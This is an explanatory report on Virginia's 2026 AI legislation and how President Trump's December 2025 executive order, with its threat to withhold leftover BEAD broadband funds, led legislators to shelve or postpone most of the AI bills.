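# Virginia's 2026 AI bills and Trump's executive order on state AI laws

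## Virginia's legislature and its earlier attempts to regulate AI

In early 2026 the Virginia General Assembly, the state's legislature, considered bills on chatbots that children use, artificial intelligence (AI) in health care and political advertisements, companies that develop AI models, and the state's own use of AI. VPM News (2026) reported that by 24 February, with two and a half weeks of the session left, legislators had scrapped most of the AI bills or postponed them until 2027.

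On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" ("the order"). In it he argued that separate state rules would create a patchwork of laws and stifle innovation. He also warned that states with AI regulation could lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal grant program to extend internet access. During Virginia's 2026 session, Virginia Public Radio's Richmond reporter, Brad Kutner, wrote in WHRO's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (20 February 2026) that legislators wanted limits on AI but the order was holding them back.

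The risk of losing federal money held some lawmakers back more than others, and the split did not follow party lines. Del. Cliff Hayes, a Democrat from Chesapeake who chairs the House committee that handled many of the bills, told Kutner that Virginia still had "$300 million out there on the hook". Sen. Bill Stanley, a Republican, said he was not worried about losing federal money.

Virginia had also struggled to pass AI laws before the order. Judging the order's effect requires knowing how the legislature handles bills in an ordinary year and what happened to its earlier attempts to regulate AI.

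### How a bill becomes law in Virginia

The General Assembly has two chambers, a House of Delegates with 100 members and a Senate with 40. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *How Bills Become Laws*, a bill goes first to a standing committee in its sponsor's chamber. If the committee "reports" the bill, or sends it on with its approval, the full chamber reads it and votes. The other chamber then repeats the process with its own committee. If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee with members from both tries to settle the differences.

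Legislators often replace the whole text of a bill with a new one, called a "substitute", while the bill keeps its number. According to the Virginia Senate's glossary *Legislative Terms*, a standing committee, a member on the chamber floor, a conference committee or the governor may propose a substitute. A bill that originally set duties for companies can therefore end up requiring a study of the subject instead.

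A bill can also stop without being voted down on the floor. A committee can table it, which normally ends its progress. The sponsor can ask for its removal, and Virginia then calls the bill "stricken". The committee can also "continue" the bill to the following year's session, which keeps it available but means it does not become law this year.

Virginia legislators can carry a bill over to the next year's session only in even-numbered years. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution No. 29* (2026), which set the rules for the session, allows bills to carry over only between sessions within the same term of the House. Voters elected delegates in November 2025 and will do so again in November 2027, so a bill can carry over from 2026 to 2027 but not to 2028. The resolution also gives committees until 16 November 2026 to finish work on the bills they carried over.

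Virginia's legislative committees often postpone, or "continue," bills. In 2026 they continued 433 of the 2,366 bills introduced, or about 18 percent, the Royal Examiner (2026) reported. The political scientist Bob Holsworth told the paper that committees sometimes do this because a bill costs money and the budget is tight. A decision to continue an AI bill is therefore weak evidence by itself that the sponsor or the committee feared Trump's executive order.

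The 2026 session opened on 14 January and lasted 60 days. Its main deadline was "crossover" on 17 February, the last day for each chamber to act on its own bills, apart from the budget. Jennifer Van Ee, Fairfax County's legislative director, called it one of the session's most significant dates in *2026 Legislative Report No. 2* (2026). From 18 February, each chamber could take up only bills that the other had passed. Kutner's report appeared three days after crossover, when House committees, including Hayes's, could begin to take up the surviving Senate bills on AI. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) calendar set 9 March as the last day for committee action and 14 March for adjournment.

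By then 1,156 bills had passed both chambers, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *General Assembly "Hot Topic" Bills* (2026). The governor had until 13 April to sign each bill, veto it, send it back with amendments, or let it become law without her signature. Legislators returned on 22 April to consider her amendments and vetoes. If they rejected her amendments to a bill, she had until 22 May to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most new laws take effect on 1 July.

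### The parties and the study commissions

In 2026 Democrats controlled both chambers of Virginia's legislature, with majorities of 64–36 in the House and 21–19 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Virginia legislative session* (2026). They also gained the governorship on 17 January, when Abigail Spanberger succeeded the Republican Glenn Youngkin. In his last speech to the legislature, Youngkin urged Democrats to keep his business-friendly policies and build a relationship with the Trump administration, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

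In 2026, as in 2025, Democrats had majorities in both chambers but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. This mattered much less under Spanberger than it had when a Republican governor was vetoing their bills. In theory, a Democratic bill on AI therefore had an easier path in 2026 than at any time in the previous four years.

Two permanent bodies do research for the legislature, and both were later involved with the AI bills. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) dates from 1997 and consists of seven delegates and five senators. According to JCOTS's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, the commission draws up a work plan each year, partly from topics that the General Assembly assigns to it by legislation. JCOTS listed chatbots and the use of AI in medicine among its topics for 2025. Hayes chairs both JCOTS and the House Committee on Communications, Technology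 and Innovation (the "House technology committee"), which decided whether many AI bills would reach the House floor.

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) has broader duties. According to the Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight, JLARC evaluates programs, analyzes policy and oversees state agencies on the General Assembly's behalf. Its work includes checking whether agencies spend money for the purposes the legislature intended.

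### The vetoed bill of 2025

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that legislators had introduced several bills to regulate AI in the 2024 session and that none had become law. Virginia already had a policy on how its own agencies should use AI, and JCOTS suggested writing that policy into statute. Its other options included an advisory committee, stronger privacy rules, and regulation of AI use by public and private bodies.

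In 2025, the legislature took up House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act. The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025) lists Del. Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, as "chief patron", Virginia's term for a bill's sponsor. The bill would have made Virginia the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive AI law, according to The National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025).

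The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from the use of an AI system and are based on traits such as race, age, sex or disability. Its final text applied to "high-risk" systems, those specifically intended to make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. These decisions covered parole, education, access to employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance, marital status and legal services.

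Under the 2025 bill, an AI output counted as a "substantial factor" in a decision only if it was the principal basis for that decision, which the bill defined as use without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. The bill also excluded 19 kinds of technology, including spreadsheets and spam filters. One exclusion covered systems that converse with consumers to answer questions, if an acceptable-use policy barred discriminatory or unlawful content. The bill therefore probably would not have covered many of the chatbots that legislators worried about a year later.

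Suppose a landlord used a program to accept or reject tenants, with nobody reviewing the results. The company that made the program, as its "developer", would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination. It would also have had to give the landlord documents on the program's intended uses, its known limits, how it had been tested and what had been done to reduce bias.

The landlord, as the "deployer", would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment before first using the program, and a new assessment before relying on a significant update. Applicants would have had a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system and how it worked. If the program rejected someone based on personal data from sources other than the applicant, the landlord would have had to give the main reasons, let the applicant correct errors, and offer an appeal, with human review where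 practicable.

The enforcement provisions in *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), as archived by AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, were fairly mild. Only the attorney general, not individuals, could sue under the act. The penalty was at most $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one, although each violation counted separately. The attorney general could also give a company 45 days to fix a problem before suing. The act would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

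The bill passed both chambers narrowly, although two Senate committees had backed it 9 to 3 and 9 to 4. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) records votes of 12 to 10 in two House committees, 51 to 47 on the House floor on 4 February 2025 and 21 to 19 in the Senate on 19 February. The House accepted the Senate's substitute the next day by 52 to 46. Democrats then held 51 seats in the House and 21 in the Senate, far too few to override a veto. Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, and the House let the veto stand on 2 April.

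In the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Youngkin wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers, and that Virginia would lose jobs, investment and new technology under the bill. He called its framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and "especially onerous" for small firms and startups without large legal departments. The complaint about small firms has some basis, since the bill exempted many insurers and health care providers but made no exception for size. The complaint about rigidity is harder to defend, because a company could meet many of the requirements by following the latest version of a recognized outside standard, such as the risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

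Business groups had made similar arguments to Youngkin. On the day of the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged him in a letter to veto the bill, arguing that regulators should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly analyzed the effect on smaller businesses. All of this happened more than eight months before Trump signed the order. By then, opposition to state AI rules as a burden on business was well established in Richmond and had already defeated the most ambitious bill.

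In the same session, Youngkin vetoed a narrower bill by Scott Surovell, the Senate majority leader, to require labels on AI content in campaign material. Hayes did not oppose AI regulation in general, and had his own narrower bill to stop courts and prosecutors from basing decisions on bail, sentencing or parole solely on an AI tool's recommendation. Youngkin proposed keeping that restriction but dropping a clause on defendants' challenges to such tools, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). Legislators were accepting some of his changes and he seemed ready to sign, Pope reported in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session, and likely for years*.

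### Hayes's caution in September 2025

JCOTS met on 3 September 2025 to look ahead to the next session. Its members discussed a University of Virginia study which suggested that existing consumer protection law had no clear rules for labeling AI-generated content. Hayes said he found some of the research intriguing, but he expected older bills that had been sent back for more work to return sooner than new ones. He was wary of new AI rules, and said in Radio IQ's *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws* (2025) that "we have to be measured in our approach" so that legislators did not do as much harm as good. He pointed out that even California had needed to amend its pioneering data privacy law.

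Del. Mike Cherry, a Republican, hoped the federal government would take the lead, though he conceded that it tended to move more slowly than the states. Members also heard an update on broadband. The Trump administration was already overhauling BEAD, and Virginia faced a possible cut in its federal money for reasons unrelated to AI. Three months before the order, the chairman whose committee would screen many of the 2026 bills was already counseling restraint.

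### The main AI bills of 2026

Most of the 2026 bills addressed a single use of AI, whereas HB 2094 had tried to cover many kinds of decisions. The list below draws on Williams Mullen's summary, WHRO's report, the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026), and other agendas of that committee and its subcommittees. HB marks a bill that began in the House, and SB marks one that began in the Senate.

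- Chatbots and children: a bill from Sen. Tara Durant, a Republican, to limit chatbots that children use, and HB 758 (Runion), which the Virginia House of Delegates listed as the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act.
- Health care: SB 269 (Favola), on the use of AI by mental health providers, and HB 669 (Maldonado), on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Other legislation concerned health insurers.
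- Political advertisements: a bill from Sen. Sadam Salim, a Democrat, to require a disclaimer on advertisements made with AI.
- Developers: SB 365 (Pekarsky), on what developers must disclose about their models, and the paired bills HB 797 (Hayes) and SB 384 (Williams Graves), on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess AI models or applications against safety standards.
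- Police and schools: HB 1294 (Clark), on disclosing the use of AI in criminal investigations; HB 1170 (Carroll), on police departments' AI policies; and the paired bills HB 1186 (Rasoul) and SB 394 (Pekarsky), on AI in classrooms.
- Employment: HB 310 (Feggans), the Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Act.

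## The executive order and the broadband money it put at risk

In his executive order, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, list the ones they found too burdensome, and withhold certain broadband money from states with listed laws. The order did not make any of these bills unlawful, but a Virginia legislator with a chatbot bill in February 2026 had to guess whether the bill would end up on the list and what the state would lose if it did.

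### Trump's case against separate state laws

Trump opened his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), with his complaints about the states. He argued that the patchwork of state rules made compliance harder, particularly for startups, that some states were pushing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some were regulating business outside their borders. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. Until it did, his administration would act against the "most onerous and excessive" ones.

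The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helps states write AI laws, counted 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026. Its slides are in the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), a packet of handouts for the commission's 6 May meeting. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide could face a different definition of "chatbot" in every state. But most such bills fail. By the coalition's count, states enacted 145 of the 1,208 they considered in 2025. There was also no national standard to replace state laws, so blocking one could leave no specific rule.

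Trump gave one example for his complaint about bias, Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination". He wrote that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. According to the coalition's slides, the Colorado law requires risk management, impact assessments and disclosure for AI systems that make important decisions about people. Those duties do not dictate a model's outputs, although a company might change the outputs to avoid liability. Virginia's HB 2094 would have imposed much the same duties, so Virginia would have been an obvious target too if Youngkin had signed the bill in 2025.

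The order does not define "onerous". A law is supposed to qualify if it conflicts with the policy in section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a minimally burdensome national framework. Almost any new duty on an AI company could count as a conflict, depending on who made the judgment.

### What federal agencies had to do

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt (override) it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

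The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify onerous laws and any that the task force should look at. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It could also include laws that Commerce thought promoted innovation.

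Also by 11 March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had to issue a policy notice making states with laws on that list ineligible for "non-deployment funds", "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are what is left of a state's BEAD allocation after its approved internet connections are paid for.

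Commerce had to evaluate existing laws, and the BEAD provision set no penalty for considering a bill. The deadline fell three days before Virginia's legislature was due to adjourn, with the governor still to act on many bills. A list published on time would therefore probably have missed most of what Virginia passed in 2026. But the order did not stop Commerce from updating the list later, so legislators could not count on their new laws staying off it.

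The order also specified no way for a listed state to regain its BEAD eligibility. The Transparency Coalition told Virginia's legislators that states could keep the money by repealing a law or agreeing not to enforce it. But the order offers non-enforcement agreements only for other federal grants.

Those other grants could add up to far more than the broadband money. Trump told every department to review its discretionary grants, which agencies have some freedom in awarding, and to decide whether it could deny them to states that enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could promise not to enforce it while receiving the money. Unlike the BEAD provision, this one plainly covered laws that states had yet to pass. But it required only a review and didn't specify how much money a state might lose.

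The order also gave assignments to two independent regulators. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to explain when federal law overrides state requirements to alter a model's truthful outputs.

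The FTC argument is that a state law making a company replace true answers with false ones would require it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. Because the company could not obey both laws, the federal one would prevail. For this argument to succeed, the government has to find a state law that actually requires false answers, and a duty to assess a system for bias does not obviously do that.

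Lastly, two White House advisers had to draft a legislative proposal for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws.

### The exemptions protected less than they seemed to

Trump told the advisers that the proposal should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. He left room to exempt other topics. Several of Virginia's bills fell into the named categories, including those on children's chatbots and on AI in police departments.

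However, the exemptions apply only to the "legislative recommendation". The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list, BEAD and other grants contain no such exemptions. Under the order's text, the Justice Department could sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could put one on its list.

Del. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored one of the chatbot bills, told VPM News that her bill was probably safe because the order left child safety to the states. That was a reasonable guess about the administration's priorities, since Trump would have had little reason to attack laws he wanted Congress to spare. But the order creates no rights enforceable against the federal government, so Virginia could not have gone to court to claim an exemption. Legislators had another reason for doubt after the White House opposed a Utah bill that dealt partly with child safety.

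The Transparency Coalition's slides are inconsistent about the order's exemptions. One describes a state policy on government use of AI as "fully protected" and carrying no risk under the order. Another, which is closer to the order's wording, warns that the exemptions are in nonbinding text and that the White House may still oppose bills that fit them.

### Why the order could not override a state law

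The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can have legal force when it rests on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president, but no statute gave Trump a general power to cancel state AI laws. If Virginia had enacted an AI law, it would have remained in force until Congress overrode it or a court blocked it. The coalition makes the same point in its slides, which quote Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, making it too.

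The task force therefore had to persuade judges, and a recent Supreme Court ruling made its argument about interstate commerce harder to win. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, or that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. Virginia could have offered a similar defense of a law on chatbots offered to Virginians.

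The other argument, that federal regulations already displace state AI laws, depends on a regulation that Congress authorized. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and its authority over AI models is doubtful. The FTC has broader power over business conduct, but a policy statement only gives the agency's view of the law and does not bind courts.

### Could NTIA add an AI condition to BEAD?

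The funding threat was harder to dismiss, because the federal government often attaches conditions to its grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. It held that a condition must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not so severe that a state has no real choice. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had violated the last requirement by threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of the average state's budget. Leftover BEAD money is a far smaller, one-time sum, so Virginia would probably have struggled to show coercion.

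The administration's best argument starts from NTIA's discretion over how BEAD money is used. The statute lists several uses, such as connecting community institutions, mapping broadband coverage, wiring apartment buildings and helping people get online. It also allows "any use determined necessary" by NTIA to further the program's goals, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Government lawyers could argue that this discretion also lets NTIA decide which states qualify.

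Trump also anticipated the question of what AI laws have to do with broadband. He required NTIA's notice to describe how fragmented AI laws threaten BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that rely on fast connections. The idea seems to be that people need good broadband partly to use AI, so laws that hold AI back also undermine the broadband program. The connection is thin, since a rule on chatbots for children does not make it harder to lay fiber.

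The bigger problem is that Congress never set the condition. The drinking-age rule in *Dole* was in a statute, but the BEAD statute has no rule about state AI laws. Choosing what a state may spend money on is also different from denying it the money because of an unrelated law. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the president needed authority from Congress to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

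Congress had also considered an AI condition for BEAD but did not adopt it. A 2025 Senate Commerce Committee document criticized a proposal to tie the money to a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, using Utah as an example. Under the proposal, NTIA would have gained "new authority" to take back Utah's $317 million if the state violated the moratorium, and could then have offered the money again on the same condition. Congress would have had little need to create this power if NTIA already had it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. Courts are wary of drawing conclusions from failed proposals, but this one does not help the administration.

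Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was a lead drafter of the broadband provisions in the 2021 infrastructure law. In a statement to Cardinal News (2026), he called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power" and said it ran counter to Congress's goal of closing the broadband gap. He has a point about the program's purpose, since denying a state money doesn't connect anyone to broadband. The statute's text is much stronger legal evidence than one senator's account five years later, and it also supports his position because it has no AI condition.

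The day after Trump signed the order, Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that experts thought it could face legal problems. *New BEAD*, an article on the broadband industry blog POTs and PANs, said some state attorneys general were willing to sue if NTIA denied their states the money. The states appear to have the stronger case, but a lawsuit can take years, and a state could go without the money in the meantime. A cautious committee chairman who believed the funding condition was illegal might still not want Virginia to be the test case.

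### How much Virginia stood to lose

Hayes used different figures. He mentioned $300 million to Kutner and, Cardinal News reported, "over $800 million" at a hearing on 23 February. At another time he used $1.48 billion.

The largest figure is Virginia's whole BEAD allocation, which NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Virginia Overview* (2026) puts at $1,481,489,573. Virginia planned to spend $545,170,411 of this on connecting 85,069 homes, businesses and other locations, or about $6,409 each. Internet providers would add $429 million of their own. Subtracting Virginia's planned spending from the allocation leaves $936,319,162, or about 63 percent.

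These figures date from 17 November 2025, and NTIA noted that they could change in the final federal review. The next day, Youngkin announced that NTIA had approved the plan (Virginia Governor's Office, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Federal Approval of Virginia’s BEAD Final Proposal*, 2025).

"Over $800 million" fits an older version of the plan. In 2025 the state proposed to spend $613 million on 127,005 locations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Looking to Get Fiber to 81 Percent of BEAD Locations* (2025). That would have left about $868 million. Before the Trump administration changed the program's rules in June 2025, the estimated cost had been $815 million, Cardinal News reported in its coverage of the rewritten proposal. The new rules dropped the preference for fiber and made it easier for cheaper technologies, such as satellite, to compete. Each cut in the cost of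 connections increased the amount left over:

| Version of Virginia's plan | Cost of connections | Left from the $1.48 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June 2025 rule change | $815 million | about $666 million |
| Proposal after the rule change | $613 million | about $868 million |
| NTIA's figures, 17 November 2025 | $545 million | $936 million |

None of these remainders is close to $300 million. The closest figure is $270 million, the drop in the cost of connections from $815 million to $545 million. This may be a coincidence, but the order refers to BEAD money "saved through" the administration's reforms. On a narrow reading, only that $270 million was at risk, because the other $666 million would have been left over even without the reforms.

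NTIA's overview, however, labels the entire $936 million as "Cost Savings", and the order would make a listed state ineligible for all non-deployment funds. The best estimate of what Virginia could have lost is therefore $936 million, which means Hayes's lowest figure was probably much too low. His highest figure was too high because the AI condition did not cover the $545 million for connections.

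Virginia had not yet received the $936 million. State officials hoped to use it to find gaps in cellular coverage and fill them through partnerships with private companies, among other projects, but they needed the Commerce Department's permission. *Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) Program*, a page from Virginia's housing department (DHCD), also describes plans to make broadband more affordable and get more people to use it. Some members of Congress feared that Commerce would return leftover BEAD money to the Treasury. At a hearing in February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised to spend it as the statute required. Virginia could have waited a long time for the money even if it had passed no AI laws.

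### Missed deadlines and the White House framework

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026, a day early. On 6 March Arielle Roth, the head of the Commerce Department's NTIA, postponed the guidance on leftover money and state AI laws, saying the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The department then missed the 11 March deadline for both the BEAD notice and the evaluation of state laws. Virginia's legislators finished their session without knowing which laws the administration considered onerous.

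A staff timeline in the Joint Commission on Technology and Science handouts also marks the FTC statement and the FCC proceeding as delayed. The FCC's 90 days, however, would begin only once Commerce published its evaluation, so Commerce's missed deadline had also pushed back the FCC's.

The White House did produce its proposal for Congress. It published a four-page National Policy Framework for AI on 20 March, six days after Virginia's scheduled adjournment. The framework is not binding. In it the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave three areas of state authority alone:

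- general laws that a state also applies to AI developers and users, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
- zoning laws that determine where companies can put AI infrastructure; and
- rules for a state's own use of AI, including in law enforcement and public education.

The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called inherently interstate. States also could not penalize developers for other people's illegal use of their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that are legal without it. A state duty on model developers would therefore be at greater risk than a policy for the state's own police.

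The framework's exception for state child-safety laws is narrower than the order's. Trump had told his advisers to spare state "child safety protections". The framework would spare "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as a ban on child sexual abuse material that applies whether or not someone used AI to make it. A law written only for chatbots might not count as generally applicable. The White House also asked Congress to require age checks, tools for parents and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, while avoiding "open-ended liability" for companies.

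### The long wait for the leftover money

Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan for the leftover money within about two months. In June, Roth promised guidance "this summer". NTIA issued a notice on 3 September, but it covered only a new round of internet connections. States could propose projects, funded from the roughly $21 billion left nationally, for places NTIA had newly identified as lacking service. Other uses would have to wait for "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

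An NTIA spokesperson said that this was the guidance Roth had promised, and that the agency first wanted to know what the new round would cost. Finding out could take months. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) lists up to 97 days to settle which locations are eligible, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review. If every stage took the full time, the round would last until about June 2027.

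The new round could also reduce what is left for other purposes. NTIA planned to cap each state's new funding at its number of eligible locations multiplied by the average cost per location in its approved plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. Virginia's average was $6,409, so 10,000 new locations would allow about $64 million. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion nationally if it covered up to a million locations. An internal NTIA estimate put the number of locations at less than half that. On either estimate, more than half of the $21 billion would remain.

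By late September, senators from both parties had lost patience. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, wrote to NTIA with Warner, the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, and two others to ask which uses it would approve. They called the new round worthwhile but said NTIA could release the other money at the same time. Roll Call reported on 29 September that the notice tying the money to state AI laws had not appeared either.

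### The Justice Department in court

The task force's first known target was Colorado's AI law, the only one Trump had named. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that xAI argued the law violated free speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection.

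The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026). In its press release, the department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause because it required companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects on groups defined by traits such as race and sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Trump's order had specified two other grounds, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. By early May, Colorado legislators had introduced a bill to replace the law.

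In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude or sexual images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which supports one side without making the government a party. Klasfeld (2026) explained in *Saturday Rewind* that Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a user creates an illegal image. A federal judge refused to halt the ban while the case continued, finding that the balance of interests heavily favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

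The Justice Department has asked to join one xAI lawsuit over a state AI law and has supported another. There is no report of it starting its own. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department created a second AI task force in November 2026, but that this one coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, which is a different job from that of the task force Trump ordered.

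### Whether any state has lost BEAD money

As of early December 2026, no state was known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. Under the order, disqualifying a state required a published list and a policy notice. By late September, NTIA had not issued the notice or released the leftover money to states without AI laws.

The threat still changed what some legislators did. Jay Luneau, a Democratic state senator in Louisiana, dropped an AI bill after learning that it put BEAD funds at risk, according to a quotation in the Transparency Coalition's slides. The federal government had made no finding that the bill was onerous.

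California's dispute with NTIA in November concerned broadband laws, not AI. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state accepted $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people. Under terms that the Trump administration had updated a year earlier, states that take BEAD money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules (which require equal treatment of websites and apps) and rules that affect broadband prices. California, however, told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override its laws.

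*NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave little weight to that letter. NTIA held that the terms still applied (The Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026). If the dispute reaches court, a judge may have to decide how far NTIA can use broadband grants to restrict state laws. A ruling for California would also weaken the administration's threat to withhold broadband money over state AI laws, but a ruling for NTIA would help the administration less, because limits on broadband regulation are much closer to BEAD's purpose than limits on AI laws.

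## How the House technology committee screened AI bills

In February 2026 the Commerce Department had not yet named any onerous state AI laws, so Virginia's legislators had to judge the risk for themselves. Most of that work fell to Del. Cliff Hayes, whose House technology committee received many of the AI bills. Hayes told VPM News that an AI bill had to pass three tests before it could advance:

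- It could not conflict with the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, the state's general privacy law.
- It could not impose a significant cost on the state. As Cardinal News reported this test, a bill could cost taxpayers money if the budget provided for it.
- It could not endanger Virginia's BEAD money under Trump's order.

The 2021 privacy law lets Virginians see, correct and delete personal data that companies hold about them. They can also refuse targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and some automated profiling used in important decisions, such as those on lending or housing. Many AI systems use this kind of data, so a carelessly drafted AI bill could give companies inconsistent duties. A sponsor could usually fix such a conflict by redrafting, because legislators can amend the privacy law. For example, the House of Delegates agenda for 23 February listed a Senate bill, SB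 338, that would have amended the law's rules on data about people's precise location.

The cost test was also routine. An AI bill often costs the state money because an agency has to write rules, collect reports or investigate complaints. If the budget doesn't fund that work, a committee has an ordinary reason to postpone the bill.

Redrafting a bill to pass the BEAD test was harder, because nobody in Richmond knew what the Commerce Department would call "onerous". Brooke Donilon, NTIA's chief of staff, told a telecommunications industry conference in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition and would publish guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). NTIA did not publish the guidance before Virginia's session ended.

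A bill could fail more than one test, so it is hard to tell how much the order mattered in a particular case. But VPM News reported that legislators whose bills failed mainly blamed the order and the risk to broadband funding.

### Who reviewed the bills

Hayes said Gov. Abigail Spanberger's office helped assess each bill's risk to the BEAD money, WHRO reported. The attorney general's office, state agencies and other interested parties also helped vet the AI bills, according to VPM News.

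The attorney general's office would have had to defend a Virginia AI law if the Justice Department challenged it, or sue if NTIA withheld the money. Hayes did not say what legal advice the office gave.

Hayes said the vetting began before Spanberger took office and before the session opened. Any review of bills against the order's final text could have started at most about five weeks before the session. He may also have been referring to the longer-running work of JCOTS, the study commission he also chairs.

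The group "flagged" bills it thought were risky. Hayes didn't list the features that led to a flag, or say whether the group voted or one participant's objection was enough. A flag had no legal force of its own. The sponsor could withdraw or rewrite the bill, or a committee could continue it to 2027.

Some of this happened in public. On 23 February Hayes told his committee that it should postpone bills that might affect the federal money, including SB 586, Sen. Saddam Salim's bill on health insurers' use of AI. The Senate had passed that bill 23 to 16 less than three weeks earlier. The committee continued SB 586 to 2027.

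Spanberger's office told VPM News that it had been working with sponsors to make sure AI bills met workers' needs and accounted for recent federal actions, particularly those that put broadband funding at risk. The office also wanted the bills to fit her goal of making Virginia "the top state in the nation for business".

That business goal was separate from Hayes's tests and unrelated to the order. It could have counted against a bill that put new duties on companies even if Trump had never threatened the broadband money. Sponsors also had good reason to listen to the governor's staff, since she could veto any bill that passed.

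### Hayes's own bill on ticket sales

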